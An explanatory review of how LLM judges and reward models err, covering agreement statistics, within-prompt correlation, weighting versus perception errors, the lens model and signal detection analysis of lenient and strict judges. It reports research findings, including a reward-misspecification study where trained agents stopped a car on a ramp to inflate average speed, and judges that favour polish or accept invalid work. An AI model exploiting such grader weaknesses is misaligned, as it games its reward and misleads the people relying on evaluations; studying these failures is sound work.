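# How LLM judges and reward models go wrong: weighing features badly versus failing to perceive them

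## What do LLM judges and reward models do, and what does their agreement with people hide?

A large language model (LLM) writes text on request, such as answers, summaries, computer code and proofs. Having people grade that text is slow and expensive, so developers give much of the work to other models. An LLM judge is a language model that receives an answer along with written grading instructions and returns a verdict. A reward model is a language model trained further, on people's preferences or on labels of correct and incorrect work, to return a number instead of prose. Both kinds of grader, and their mistakes, now influence which models top the leaderboards and what new models learn.

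### Kinds of grader

The simplest judges score one answer at a time. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, asked GPT-5 to consider an answer's helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness and give it a whole number from 0 to 100. Other judges see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints an influential prompt for such comparisons, which tells the judge not to favor an answer for its length, its position or the name of the assistant that wrote it. Comparison is the usual way to collect preferences, while single scores suit tasks that need an absolute mark, such as grading a student's solution, as *RealMath-Eval* (2026) explains. Comparing every pair also takes more judgments, because four answers need four scores but six comparisons.

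A rubric grader checks a reply against a written list of criteria. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well models answer health questions, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026). Physicians wrote the criteria and gave each one positive or negative points. A grader model, GPT-4.1, checks whether a reply meets each criterion, and the points add up to a score. Models can also write the criteria. The rubric-based reward models in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) pair a generator, which proposes criteria for an instruction, with a judge that applies them.

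A verifier gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether a solution is correct or a piece of work meets a criterion. If it has a reference answer, it may need to do little more than check for a match. Verification is harder when the work is a long research report or a program that an AI agent has written. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested judges on criteria for those two kinds of work and found substantial noise even in frontier models. A majority vote over several verdicts helped consistently, but each extra vote helped less.

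The standard reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, a scalar. Its training data are pairs of answers in which a person (or another model) has marked one as preferred. To turn such pairs into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring answer A to answer B the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

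Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which pushes the preferred answer's score up relative to the other's. Each pair records which answer won but not why.

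Two further designs score solutions to reasoning tasks. An outcome reward model estimates, at each token (a word or piece of a word), the probability that the solution will end in a correct answer. Its training labels depend only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer through a bad step counts as good throughout. A process reward model scores each step, typically as correct, neutral or incorrect. Either people or a program can supply the labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a common automatic method, in which a model continues the solution many times from a given step and the step's label is the fraction of continuations that reach the known answer.

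### Where the verdicts go

Benchmarks are the most visible use of LLM judges. A judge reads many models' answers to the same questions, and the benchmark ranks the models by the judge's average verdicts. Errors on single answers matter less here, as long as they don't favor one model over another.

Graders also filter data. In *RubricHub* (2026), several models answer each question, a rubric grader scores every answer between 0 and 1, and the pipeline discards those below a threshold. The highest-scoring answer that remains becomes an example for fine-tuning, which means training a model further on chosen texts.

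Best-of-n selection applies the same idea when a model is in use. The model generates n candidate answers to one prompt, a grader scores them, and the user sees the top one. The model's weights do not change. Process reward models can also cut off unpromising lines of reasoning before they finish. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) covers this use and others.

In reinforcement learning, the grader's score becomes the reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO, in which the model in training writes eight answers to a prompt and a judge scores each from 0 to 9. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score, divides by the group's spread, and makes the above-average answers more likely in future. Raising or lowering all eight scores by the same amount therefore has no effect on training. Such shifts don't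 affect best-of-n selection either. Both uses depend on whether the grader can rank answers to the same prompt.

### Checking graders against people

Researchers usually validate a grader by comparing its verdicts with human labels. Measurement theorists call this convergent validity: a new measure earns trust by correlating with one that people already accept. The result is often a single number. It may be the percentage of verdicts that match, a correlation between scores, or a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that chance would produce. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

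$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Correcting for chance can lower agreement a lot. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that in the part of HealthBench that checks graders against doctors, physicians marked the criterion as met in 77% of their judgments. A grader that always answered "met" would match 77% of those labels but have a kappa of zero. Real annotators also score much higher on raw agreement than on kappa. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people labeling the errors of AI agents agreed 86.8% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.47. An LLM agreed with them 88.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.54.

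Kappa still combines different kinds of mistakes into one number. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are flawed. One judge accepts ten of the flawed answers and gets everything else right. Another catches all twenty but also rejects ten sound answers. Both agree with the labels 90% of the time, but they make opposite mistakes. *UDHRBench* (2026), which asks judges to spot human-rights violations in model answers, found both patterns among judges that reproduced human labels reasonably well. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers, and ChatGPT did the reverse.

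High overall agreement can also hide errors that cluster in one kind of answer. The judges in *CulturalRiddles* (2026) agreed with human annotators at a kappa of about 0.8, close to the annotators' agreement with each other. Yet each judge rejected 25–29% of answers that were valid but differed from the expected solution, compared with about 5% of answers that people had labeled simply as correct.

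### A respectable correlation and a poor choice

Landesberg measured how much this hurts best-of-n selection. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four candidate answers to each. All four came from Llama models, and two came from the same setup, so the candidates were often close in quality. GPT-5 scored every answer, and the study compared its scores with reference scores between 0 and 1.

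Across all the answers, the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47, and Landesberg says many teams would consider a judge safe to use at that level. Landesberg then subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores and correlated what was left. This within-prompt correlation, which matters for choosing among four answers to the same prompt, was 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Some prompts drew weak answers from every candidate and others drew good ones, and the judge could track that pattern without identifying the best of the four answers.

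To express the practical result, Landesberg used a quantity called recovery:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of perfect picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}$$

The judge captured 21.0% of the possible gain from having four answers to choose from. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick.

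Ties caused part of the problem, because the judge used only about 20 distinct values on a scale from 0 to 100 and gave two answers to the same prompt identical scores in 67% of comparisons. Landesberg gives an example with four candidates of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same top score, the system picks one at random and gets an average quality of about 0.74. The global correlation can still be high, because the judge may be right that the prompt was easy.

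A smaller test on 500 prompts showed the same gap in five other judges:

| Judge | Global correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Better judges clearly exist, so the 21% figure doesn't apply to all judges. Results also depend on what is in the test set. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the main data, the global correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, though the judge was no better at separating similar answers.

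Landesberg took the reference scores ready-made from an earlier pipeline. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) used what appears to be the same material and named GPT-5 as the source of its reference labels. The 0.47 is therefore probably agreement with a model's scores, not with human votes. The gap does not depend on the source of those scores, though. On 512 mathematics problems with objectively right and wrong answers, Landesberg found a global correlation of 0.38, a within-prompt correlation of 0.30 and a recovery of about 30%.

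Liu and colleagues found a similar disconnect in training. After fine-tuning, judges that reasoned before scoring and judges that did not had fairly similar agreement with a stronger reference judge. But the reference judge gave very different ratings to the models trained against the two kinds of judge.

### The people on the other side of the comparison

Human labels are an imperfect standard too. In the HealthBench data that Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed, physicians disagreed about whether a reply met a criterion in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Little of this disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others, since differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in the labels. Physician and criterion together left 81.8% of the variance unexplained. Some of the disagreement came from gaps in the information the physicians had. Missing context or an ambiguous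 question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect.

The usual remedy is to pool several ratings into one, which can distort the comparison between people and a judge. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reexamined three benchmarks on which LLMs grade software work. For nearly half of the commit messages (the notes programmers attach to code changes), the six raters differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. Earlier comparisons had scored the judge against the panel's median but scored people against one another's individual ratings, which are noisier. The paper instead scored each person against the median of the others. In this fairer comparison, the best judges from all three original studies fell below the human baseline overall. The judge still seemed to beat people on some contested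 items, but for code summaries, a held-out human put in the judge's place showed the same apparent advantage, which came from selecting items on which the other raters disagreed.

LLM judges and human annotators may also be given different instructions. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) compared how three papers used a well-known set of human ratings of summaries. The original annotators had rated fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Only one of the three papers gave its judge the original definition of fluency, and the papers' scales included 1 to 3 and 1 to 100. Even if the judge's ratings correlate with the human ones, the two may not measure the same quality.

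Human mistakes can also follow a pattern. An annotator may reward a confident tone in a wrong answer, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. A judge that does the same will agree with the label and look accurate. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct a judge's measured error rates when the human error rates are known. But the correction assumes that judge and human err independently once the true answer is fixed, which is not the case if both favor confident prose.

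Even perfect labels would not record how a judge reached a wrong verdict. Landesberg also had GPT-5 compare answers side by side. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 had given both answers the same score when judging them separately, although the reference preferred one. When asked to compare them, it nearly always chose one, and it was right 78.5% of the time. However, in a small test with four candidates and all six pairwise comparisons, comparison did worse than separate scoring. In the tied pairs, GPT-5 may have registered the difference all along and lost it when rounding to a coarse score, or it may have registered the difference only when it saw the two answers together.

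When a judge gives an ordinary wrong verdict, it is also unclear whether it gave the worse answer's flaw too little weight or missed the flaw. Suppose a judge prefers the longer of two medical answers, though the longer one gives a dangerous dose. It may have detected the dose but given more weight to the extra detail, or it may not have detected the dose.

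## What is the difference between weighing a feature wrongly and failing to perceive it?

A simple model keeps apart the two possible explanations for a judge that prefers the answer with the dangerous dose. Treat an answer as a list of features, meaning properties that could bear on the verdict, such as a false claim, a missing fact or the answer's length. Let $x_i$ be the true value of feature $i$, and $\hat{x}_i$ the value the judge registers. The judge's score $S$ adds up the registered features, each multiplied by the weight $w_i$ the judge gives it. The answer's real quality $Q$ uses the true values and the right weights, $w_i^*$:

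$$S = \sum_i w_i \hat{x}_i \qquad\qquad Q = \sum_i w_i^* x_i$$

For each feature, the gap between the two splits into two parts:

$$w_i\hat{x}_i - w_i^* x_i = (w_i - w_i^*)\,\hat{x}_i + w_i^*(\hat{x}_i - x_i)$$

The first part is a weighting error, in which the judge registers the feature but gives it too much or too little influence. The second part is a perception error, in which the judge fails to register a relevant feature or registers it wrongly. ("Perception" here doesn't imply experience.) Real judges need not add anything up, and some flaws work more like vetoes than deductions. But the model is still useful because either error can produce the same wrong verdict, and each needs a different fix.

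### Two judges with the same wrong verdict

Suppose only two features matter, correctness with a true weight of 3 and polish with a true weight of 1. Answer A is correct and plain, so it is worth 3. Answer B is wrong and polished, so it is worth 1.

Judge M registers both features accurately but gives correctness a weight of 1 and polish a weight of 2. It scores A at 1 and B at 2. Judge P has the true weights but registers both answers as correct, so it scores A at 3 and B at 3 + 1 = 4. Both judges pick B. Three changes to the situation bring out the difference:

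| Change | Judge M (A, B) | Judge P (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2: picks B | 3, 4: picks B |
| Someone points out B's error | 1, 2: picks B | 3, 1: picks A |
| The instructions put correctness first (weights 3 and 1) | 3, 1: picks A | 3, 4: picks B |
| Someone makes A as polished as B | 3, 2: picks A | 4, 4: tie |

M had already detected the error, so pointing it out doesn't help. P doesn't improve however much the weight on correctness is raised. Even at a weight of 100, it scores A at 100 and B at 101. If the two answers are equally polished, the difference that M overweights is gone, but P gives them the same score.

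Real judges with similar error rates can also make different kinds of errors. For *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark of how well models remember their users, a linguist read the cases in which two judges contradicted the human labels. POLLUX did so on 77 questions (5.0%) and DeepSeek-R1 on 96 (6.2%). DeepSeek-R1 more often failed to recognize that two answers meant the same thing, which is a perception error. POLLUX more often wrote mostly plausible reasoning and then gave a verdict that contradicted it. In those cases, POLLUX had apparently registered what mattered, but this didn't influence the verdict as it should have.

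### The lens model

Psychologists have long analyzed human judges with the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik. It assumes that a judge cannot observe the thing being judged directly and has to infer it from cues. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* gives the example of physicians who examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and estimated how long each patient would survive. The researcher correlated these estimates with the number of months each patient actually survived. Researchers who use the lens model call this correlation "achievement."

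The usual version, which *Brunswik’s fundamental principle explained* sets out, fits two linear functions to the same cues $X_j$. One predicts the true outcome $Y_e$ and the other predicts the individual judge's verdict $Y_i$:

$$Y_e = \sum_j \beta_{e,j} X_j + \epsilon_e \qquad\qquad Y_i = \sum_j \beta_{i,j} X_j + \epsilon_i$$

Comparing the two sets of weights shows whether the judge relies on each cue as much as it deserves. The lens model equation then breaks achievement, $r_a$, into components:

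$$r_a = R_s\,R_e\,G + C\sqrt{(1-R_s^2)(1-R_e^2)}$$

Here $R_e$ is how well the cues predict the outcome, and $R_s$ is how consistently the judge's verdicts follow a linear function of the cues. $G$ is the correlation between the linear predictions of the outcome and of the verdicts, so it is high when the judge's weights match the right ones. $C$ measures agreement that the linear functions don't capture. If $C$ is zero, $R_e$ is 0.8 and $R_s$ is 0.9, the verdicts of a judge with perfectly matched weights have a correlation of 0.72 with the outcome, compared with 0.36 for a judge with a $G$ of 0.5.

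Both functions use the cues as the researcher measured them, not as the judge registered them, so a perception error shows up as a wrong weight. If Judge P registers every answer as correct, correctness never changes its scores, and a regression on those scores will recover a weight of 0 for correctness and 1 for polish. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, compare weights of this kind by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated. By that measure, M's weights have a similarity of 0.71 to the true ones and P's recovered weights only 0.32, so P would look worse at weighing than M even though P's actual weights match the true ones exactly.

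Noticing a feature only some of the time has the same average effect as giving it less weight. A judge that gives correctness a weight of 3 but notices only a third of wrong answers will deduct an average of one point per wrong answer, as will a judge that notices every wrong answer and gives correctness a weight of 1.

*The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements* compared nurses' judgments of written cases with their judgments of physically simulated patients. The nurses were less accurate with the simulated patients. In the decomposition, the decline came from a lower $G$, while their consistency did not change. This result doesn't show whether the nurses weighed the vital signs differently at the bedside or failed to notice some of them. Stable consistency is evidence against haphazard attention, but a nurse who overlooks the same sign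 every time would be just as consistent.

In 1995 the psychologist David Funder separated these two errors in a model of how people judge personality. A textbook summary from W. W. Norton lists the model's four conditions for an accurate judgment: a cue must bear on the trait (relevance), and the judge must have access to it (availability), notice it (detection) and use it properly (utilization). Failures of the last two conditions are perception errors and weighting errors, respectively.

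Availability matters for LLM judges because some flaws can't be spotted from the answer alone. For example, a summary may contradict an article that the judge never received. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) sorted 49 categories of flaws by where the evidence for them lies, and compared the share of flaws a judge caught with and without the source. Adding the source raised that share by 0.21 on average when all the evidence lay outside the answer, but lowered it by 0.10 when all the evidence lay within the answer. So a judge can make a perception error just because it lacks a document, and a better judge with the same inputs would make it too.

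Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, applies Funder's split to the inside of a language model, using two lenses in a row. The first, encoding, turns the cues in a text into an internal representation, which is a pattern of activations in the network. The second, readout, turns that representation into an answer. Researchers can only infer how a person uses cues from that person's judgments, but they can record and change a language model's activations. Laubrock trains probes, small classifiers that predict the truth from the activations, and compares them with the model's own answers, which often did much worse in these experiments. Roughly, encoding failures are perception errors and readout failures are weighting errors. Readout can even count evidence for one answer toward the other, which in the feature-and-weight model is a weight with the wrong sign.

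### A precedent from faulty reward functions

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, drew a similar distinction for reward functions, the formulas that score an agent's behavior during training. They built nine faulty proxy rewards in four simulations: road traffic, a COVID outbreak, an Atari game and insulin dosing. They trained agents on each proxy and tracked what happened to the true reward as the agents became more capable. They sorted the faults into three classes:

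| Class | What is wrong with the proxy | Example | True reward fell in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | It has the right goals but the wrong relative importance | Too small a penalty for acceleration | 1 of 4 cases |
| Ontological | It uses different goals to capture the same concept | Average speed in place of commute time | 3 of 4 cases |
| Scope | It measures the goals over a restricted domain | Speed on highways but not on local streets | 1 of 1 case |

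The agent that maximized average speed controlled a car trying to merge onto a highway. Smaller models let the car merge, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but it made the average commute longer because the car on the ramp was stuck.

Misweighting corresponds to a weighting error. The other two classes are closer to perception errors, because the proxy responds to a stand-in for what matters or covers only part of it. Nine hand-built cases are too few to show that these faults do more harm than misweighting, though the counts may lean that way. The summary also understates the harm from misweighting, because it marks the misweighted Atari reward as harmless even though Pan and colleagues report that longer training on that reward eventually reduced the true reward.

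The parallel is weakest for one of the COVID rewards, which ignores the political cost of restrictions. Pan and colleagues classify this omission as ontological, but leaving a term out of a sum is the same as giving it a weight of zero, which sounds like an extreme misweighting. The distinction matters for a judge that reads an answer and can overlook part of it, but not for a formula, which doesn't read anything.

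### Hard cases

A third judge, Z, registers B's error but gives correctness a weight of 0 and polish a weight of 1. It scores A at 0 and B at 1. Both scores are exactly 3 points below Judge P's, so the two judges rank the answers the same way. Both also produce a tie when the answers are equally polished. A weight of zero can therefore produce the same verdicts as failing to perceive the error. The other two changes do separate the judges. Pointing out B's error corrects P's ranking but not Z's, while telling the judge to put correctness first corrects Z's but not P's.

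A zero weight sometimes seems more likely than a failure to perceive the feature. In Laubrock's data, post-trained models ignored first-person pronouns when judging whether hotel reviews were genuine, although these pronouns were the most valid single cue. It seems unlikely that the models failed to detect the word "I".

A feature can also be present in an early part of the computation and lost before the verdict. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 judges on pairs in which the answer that looks better is the worse one. The verdicts matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, while a probe on the judges' activations matched them 84.6% of the time. After the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, the probe still reached 68.6%. They establish that a probe can decode the information and that changing the activations changes the verdict,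 but not that the judge used the information.

Whether this is a weighting error depends on what counts as perceiving a feature. If a feature counts as perceived whenever a probe can decode it, the judges perceived which answer was better but gave that too little weight. But a probe learns from human labels, and it may combine information in the activations that the judge never combines. A stricter test is whether the judge uses the feature when given a general instruction, such as to put correctness first, without anyone pointing to the flaw. If it does, the judge probably perceived the feature but gave it too little weight.

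Whether an error is one of weighing or perception can also depend on which feature is being considered. A judge infers correctness from smaller cues, such as whether each line of algebra follows from the last, and perhaps from a confident tone. If it relies too much on tone, it will judge some wrong answers to be correct. That is a weighing error if the feature is tone and a perception error if the feature is correctness, so a diagnosis has to name the feature. Telling this judge to value correctness more would not help, because its mistake is in how it decides what is correct.

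The level at which an attribute is measured can affect whether people seem to act on their priorities. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports on 1,396 participants who said how much they valued seven attributes, such as factuality, and then rated answers from 21 models. Participants who prioritized an attribute tended to prefer answers from models that other people perceived as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on a text measure designed to match it. An analyst with only the text measures could conclude that people don't act on their stated priorities. As Chen and colleagues point out, a mismatch between the weights people state and those recovered from their ratings can come from a lack of self-insight, inconsistent judgment, or measuring something other than what the judge had in mind.

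A judge that follows a rubric faithfully will give no weight to a feature the rubric never mentions, whether or not the judge perceived it. In that case, the person who wrote the rubric made the error, and the judge may not be at fault.

Random inconsistency is a third kind of error, which one can represent by adding a random term to the score. It lowers $R_s$ in the lens model equation. Grading the same answer several times reveals it, and averaging the results reduces it. Repeated grading and averaging would not help M or P, because they pick B every time.

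Sometimes, though, the randomness affects whether the judge perceives a feature at all. Suppose a judge has a one-in-three chance of noticing a flaw in each run, and the runs are independent. A majority vote over three runs will catch the flaw only 26% of the time, less often than a single run. Rejecting the answer whenever any of the three runs finds the flaw would catch it 70% of the time, but would also reject more answers that are sound.

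Failures of perception can be as systematic as weighting errors, so the word "bias" can apply to both. Whenever a wrong, polished answer competes with a correct, plain one, Judge P picks the polished one. Someone who tallied its verdicts would report a bias toward polish, even though P weights polish correctly and only misses the error that should have outweighed it. Similarly, a judge that never detects missing facts will favor answers that leave facts out, even if it gives brevity no weight.

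### Can verdicts alone separate the two errors?

In general they cannot, however many of them one collects. Take any judge that registers every feature accurately and has the wrong weights $w_i$. Now imagine a second judge that has the right weights, all of them above zero, but registers each feature as

$$\hat{x}_i = \frac{w_i}{w_i^*}\,x_i.$$

Multiplying the registered value by the true weight gives $w_i x_i$, so the two judges give every answer the same score. Judge M's scores could equally come from a judge that has the true weights but registers correctness at a third of its real value and polish at double.

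In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann proved a more general result about people. They imagine an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation and wants to separate the person's goals from their way of pursuing them, including biases and mistakes. For any set of goals, some way of pursuing them produces exactly the observed behavior. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. One of the simplest explanations is the absurd one that the person has no goals and just behaves this way. And for any sensible explanation, there is another about as simple in which the person wants the exact opposite and is perversely bad at getting it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a milder form of the problem. People can have false beliefs as well as unusual preferences,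 so a few of their actions are often consistent with more than one set of preferences. Someone who walks past a good restaurant may dislike it or may not know it is there.

A judge can also reject a faulty answer without perceiving its fault. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) showed two judges both the current and outdated versions of a document, along with answers that relied on a clause from the outdated one. The judges objected to 62% and 76% of these answers, but they objected to the right clause because it was no longer in force in only 33% and 24%. The exact figures are uncertain because a human annotator agreed with the automatic scoring of the judges' reasons in only 35 of 50 test cases. Still, the judges evidently missed the actual fault in many of the answers they objected to.

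A judge's explanations don't always show which kind of error it made. *RealMath-Eval* examined 64 student solutions on which Gemini 3 Pro's score differed from the expert's by at least two points. In 26 cases the disagreement was about how severely to penalize a calculation or copying mistake, which suggests a weighting error. Another 18 concerned skipped steps and nonstandard presentation, where the weights may have come from the prompt, which told the judge to focus on mathematical understanding rather than formatting. The remaining 20 involved gaps in the student's logic. The paper defines this category as the judge overlooking such gaps, which would be a perception error, but its discussion of the results describes the judge as too lenient about them, which would be a weighting error.

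Researchers can answer this objection by changing what the judge registers or what it values, as in the example of M and P, and seeing which change corrects the verdict. Weller and Barkett tried changing what the judge values. They gave ten models structured profiles of 1,000 fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights, with 45 yes-or-no features coded in advance. The profiles spelled out the relevant features, which left relatively little room for perception errors. Still, the similarity between the weights the models gave the features and the court's weights ranged from −0.21 to 0.84. When the researchers told the models which features the court treated as strong, moderate or weak indicators, the similarity rose by 0.91 for GPT-5.4-nano and by 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

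The same method hardly worked on German credit decisions. Telling five models the bank's weights raised their similarity by between 0.01 and 0.24, and no model ended above 0.21, partly because the models did not fully adopt the bank's weights for protected attributes such as sex and foreign-worker status. So if an instruction about priorities fails to change a judge's verdict, the judge may have perceived the feature but not adopted the new weights.

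Interventions also depend on assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observing behavior in more situations is not enough without some assumption about how goals lead to actions. With a judge, we have to assume that pointing out an error changes whether the judge registers it and not how much weight it gives the error, and that an instruction about priorities does the reverse. Either assumption can fail. A note about a mistake in B's algebra may suggest that the user especially cares about algebra. An instruction to put correctness first may lead the judge to recheck the algebra and find a mistake it had missed, in which case the remedy meant for M would fix P.

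One check is to ask the judge separately whether B is correct. If it answers no and still prefers B, that suggests it detected the error but gave it too little weight, although the direct question may have prompted a check that the judge skipped when it compared the two answers. If it answers yes, it probably missed the error.

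## Can the judge not tell good from bad, or is it only too lenient or too strict?

A judge's verdicts alone can't show whether it misweighed a flaw or missed it, but they can show whether it has trouble telling good work from bad or is only too lenient or too strict. A judge that accepts a lot of bad work may be poor at telling the two apart, or it may do so fairly well but demand too much evidence before it rejects anything. Accuracy mixes these two problems, but signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception under uncertainty, measures each one separately.

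### Two distributions and a threshold

Suppose a judge combines everything that counts against an answer into one quantity, the evidence of a flaw. Flawed answers usually produce more of it than sound ones, but a subtle error may produce very little, and a correct proof may look suspicious because it takes an unusual approach. On a graph, the sound and flawed answers form overlapping bell curves, with the flawed answers further to the right. The judge rejects an answer when the evidence exceeds a threshold.

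The hit rate $H$ is the share of flawed answers that the judge rejects, and the false-alarm rate $FA$ is the share of sound answers that it rejects. Lowering the threshold raises both. As long as the curves overlap, no threshold rejects every flawed answer without also rejecting some sound ones.

Suppose both curves have a standard deviation of 1, with the sound answers centered on 0 and the flawed ones on $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime"). Let $z$ be the function that converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84) \approx 1$. If the threshold is at $t$, then $z(FA) = -t$ and $z(H) = d' - t$. Subtracting one from the other leaves $d'$, and averaging them gives the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the curves, with the sign reversed:

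$$d' = z(H) - z(FA) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(FA)\right]$$

Here $d'$ is the judge's sensitivity, which is zero if the curves coincide and grows as they move apart. The criterion $c$ is zero for a neutral threshold, positive for a lenient judge and negative for a strict one. A judge that catches 84% of flawed answers and rejects 16% of sound ones has a $d'$ of 2 and a $c$ of 0. If it becomes more lenient, so that $c$ rises to 1 while $d'$ stays at 2, it will catch only 50% of flawed answers but reject just 2% of sound ones.

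People move their thresholds when the payoffs for hits and false alarms change, which is why *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes the threshold, or criterion, as flexible. The same threshold can therefore be right for one purpose and wrong for another, whereas higher sensitivity helps with any purpose.

### Judges that accept almost everything

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models on feedback for beginner programmers. Each model wrote comments on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students, and then all 14 judged whether the comments were valid. Human experts had labeled the comments from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but typically caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. The paper calls this agreeableness bias.

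Consider a judge exactly at those two bounds. It has a hit rate of 0.25 and a false-alarm rate of 0.04, so

$$d' = -0.67 - (-1.75) \approx 1.08 \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(-0.67 - 1.75) \approx 1.21$$

This judge is very lenient, but a stricter threshold would not make it good. At a neutral threshold, it would catch about 70% of the invalid comments and reject about 30% of the valid ones. To catch 96% of the invalid comments, it would have to reject 75% of the valid ones.

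Gemini 2.5 Pro was stricter than the judge in the example but hardly any better at telling valid comments from invalid ones. It caught 53.5% of the invalid comments, more than any other judge, but it also accepted the smallest share of valid ones, 83.8%. These rates give a $d'$ of about 1.07 and a $c$ of about 0.45.

Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so leniency raises accuracy. The judge in the example would be right 91% of the time, compared with 70% if it had a neutral threshold. Accepting every comment unread would be right 92.5% of the time. But whether the judge is too lenient depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. With so few invalid comments, the theory implies that a neutral threshold is best only if accepting an invalid comment is about 12 times as bad as rejecting a valid one. If it is about three times as bad, the judge's own threshold is close to ideal.

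Voting didn't help much. A majority vote of the 14 judges caught 19.2% of the invalid comments. When Jain and colleagues let any four judges veto a comment, they caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. That gives a $d'$ of about 1.2, only slightly higher than for the single judge in the example. All 14 judges missed 26% of the invalid comments. If each judge had an independent 25% chance of catching an invalid comment, all 14 would miss only about 2% of them, so the judges tended to miss the same ones.

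### Judges that become stricter when they read a longer explanation

LLM judges can also be too strict. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found judges that caught nearly every error but rejected a lot of correct work. Five models reviewed an assistant's restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. Each task listed the user's requirements, such as a low price, good food and good service, along with several restaurants and excerpts from real Yelp reviews. The assistant recommended a restaurant that met either every requirement or all but one. The instructions told the judges that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should check its claims against the evidence.

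The researchers varied the assistant's account of how it had reached its recommendation, which they call a procedural trace. Each judge reviewed every recommendation with no trace, with a four-step summary, with a walkthrough of every requirement, and with a longer walkthrough which added that the assistant had re-examined one requirement and confirmed it. When the recommendation was wrong, this was the requirement the restaurant violated. The researchers also varied whether each review excerpt was labeled with the name of the restaurant it described. They tested correct and incorrect versions of each recommendation and ran every combination three times, which produced 4,560 judgments, of which 4,551 were usable.

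The false assurances didn't fool the judges. The overall hit rate was 99.3% without a trace and 100% with the longest one, and it never fell below 94.7% for any judge in any condition. In 98.1% of these hits, the judge named the requirement that the restaurant actually violated. False alarms, however, rose sharply in the three open-weight models:

| Judge | Unlabeled reviews: no trace → longest trace | Labeled reviews: no trace → longest trace |
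|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |

The other two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, changed much less. With unlabeled reviews, false-alarm rates rose from 22% to 30% for Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 37% for Opus 4.7. The trace had no clear effect on either judge when the reviews were labeled.

Part of the problem was that the reviews had no labels, so a judge could not tell which restaurant a complaint about prices referred to. Judges gave this reason for about 60% of false alarms, and never gave it once labels were added. In about half of the remaining false alarms, the judge treated a requirement as violated because no review confirmed that the restaurant met it. The judges' stated confidence was not always useful for spotting false alarms. Qwen's averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it rejected a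 correct recommendation and 94.9 when it accepted one.

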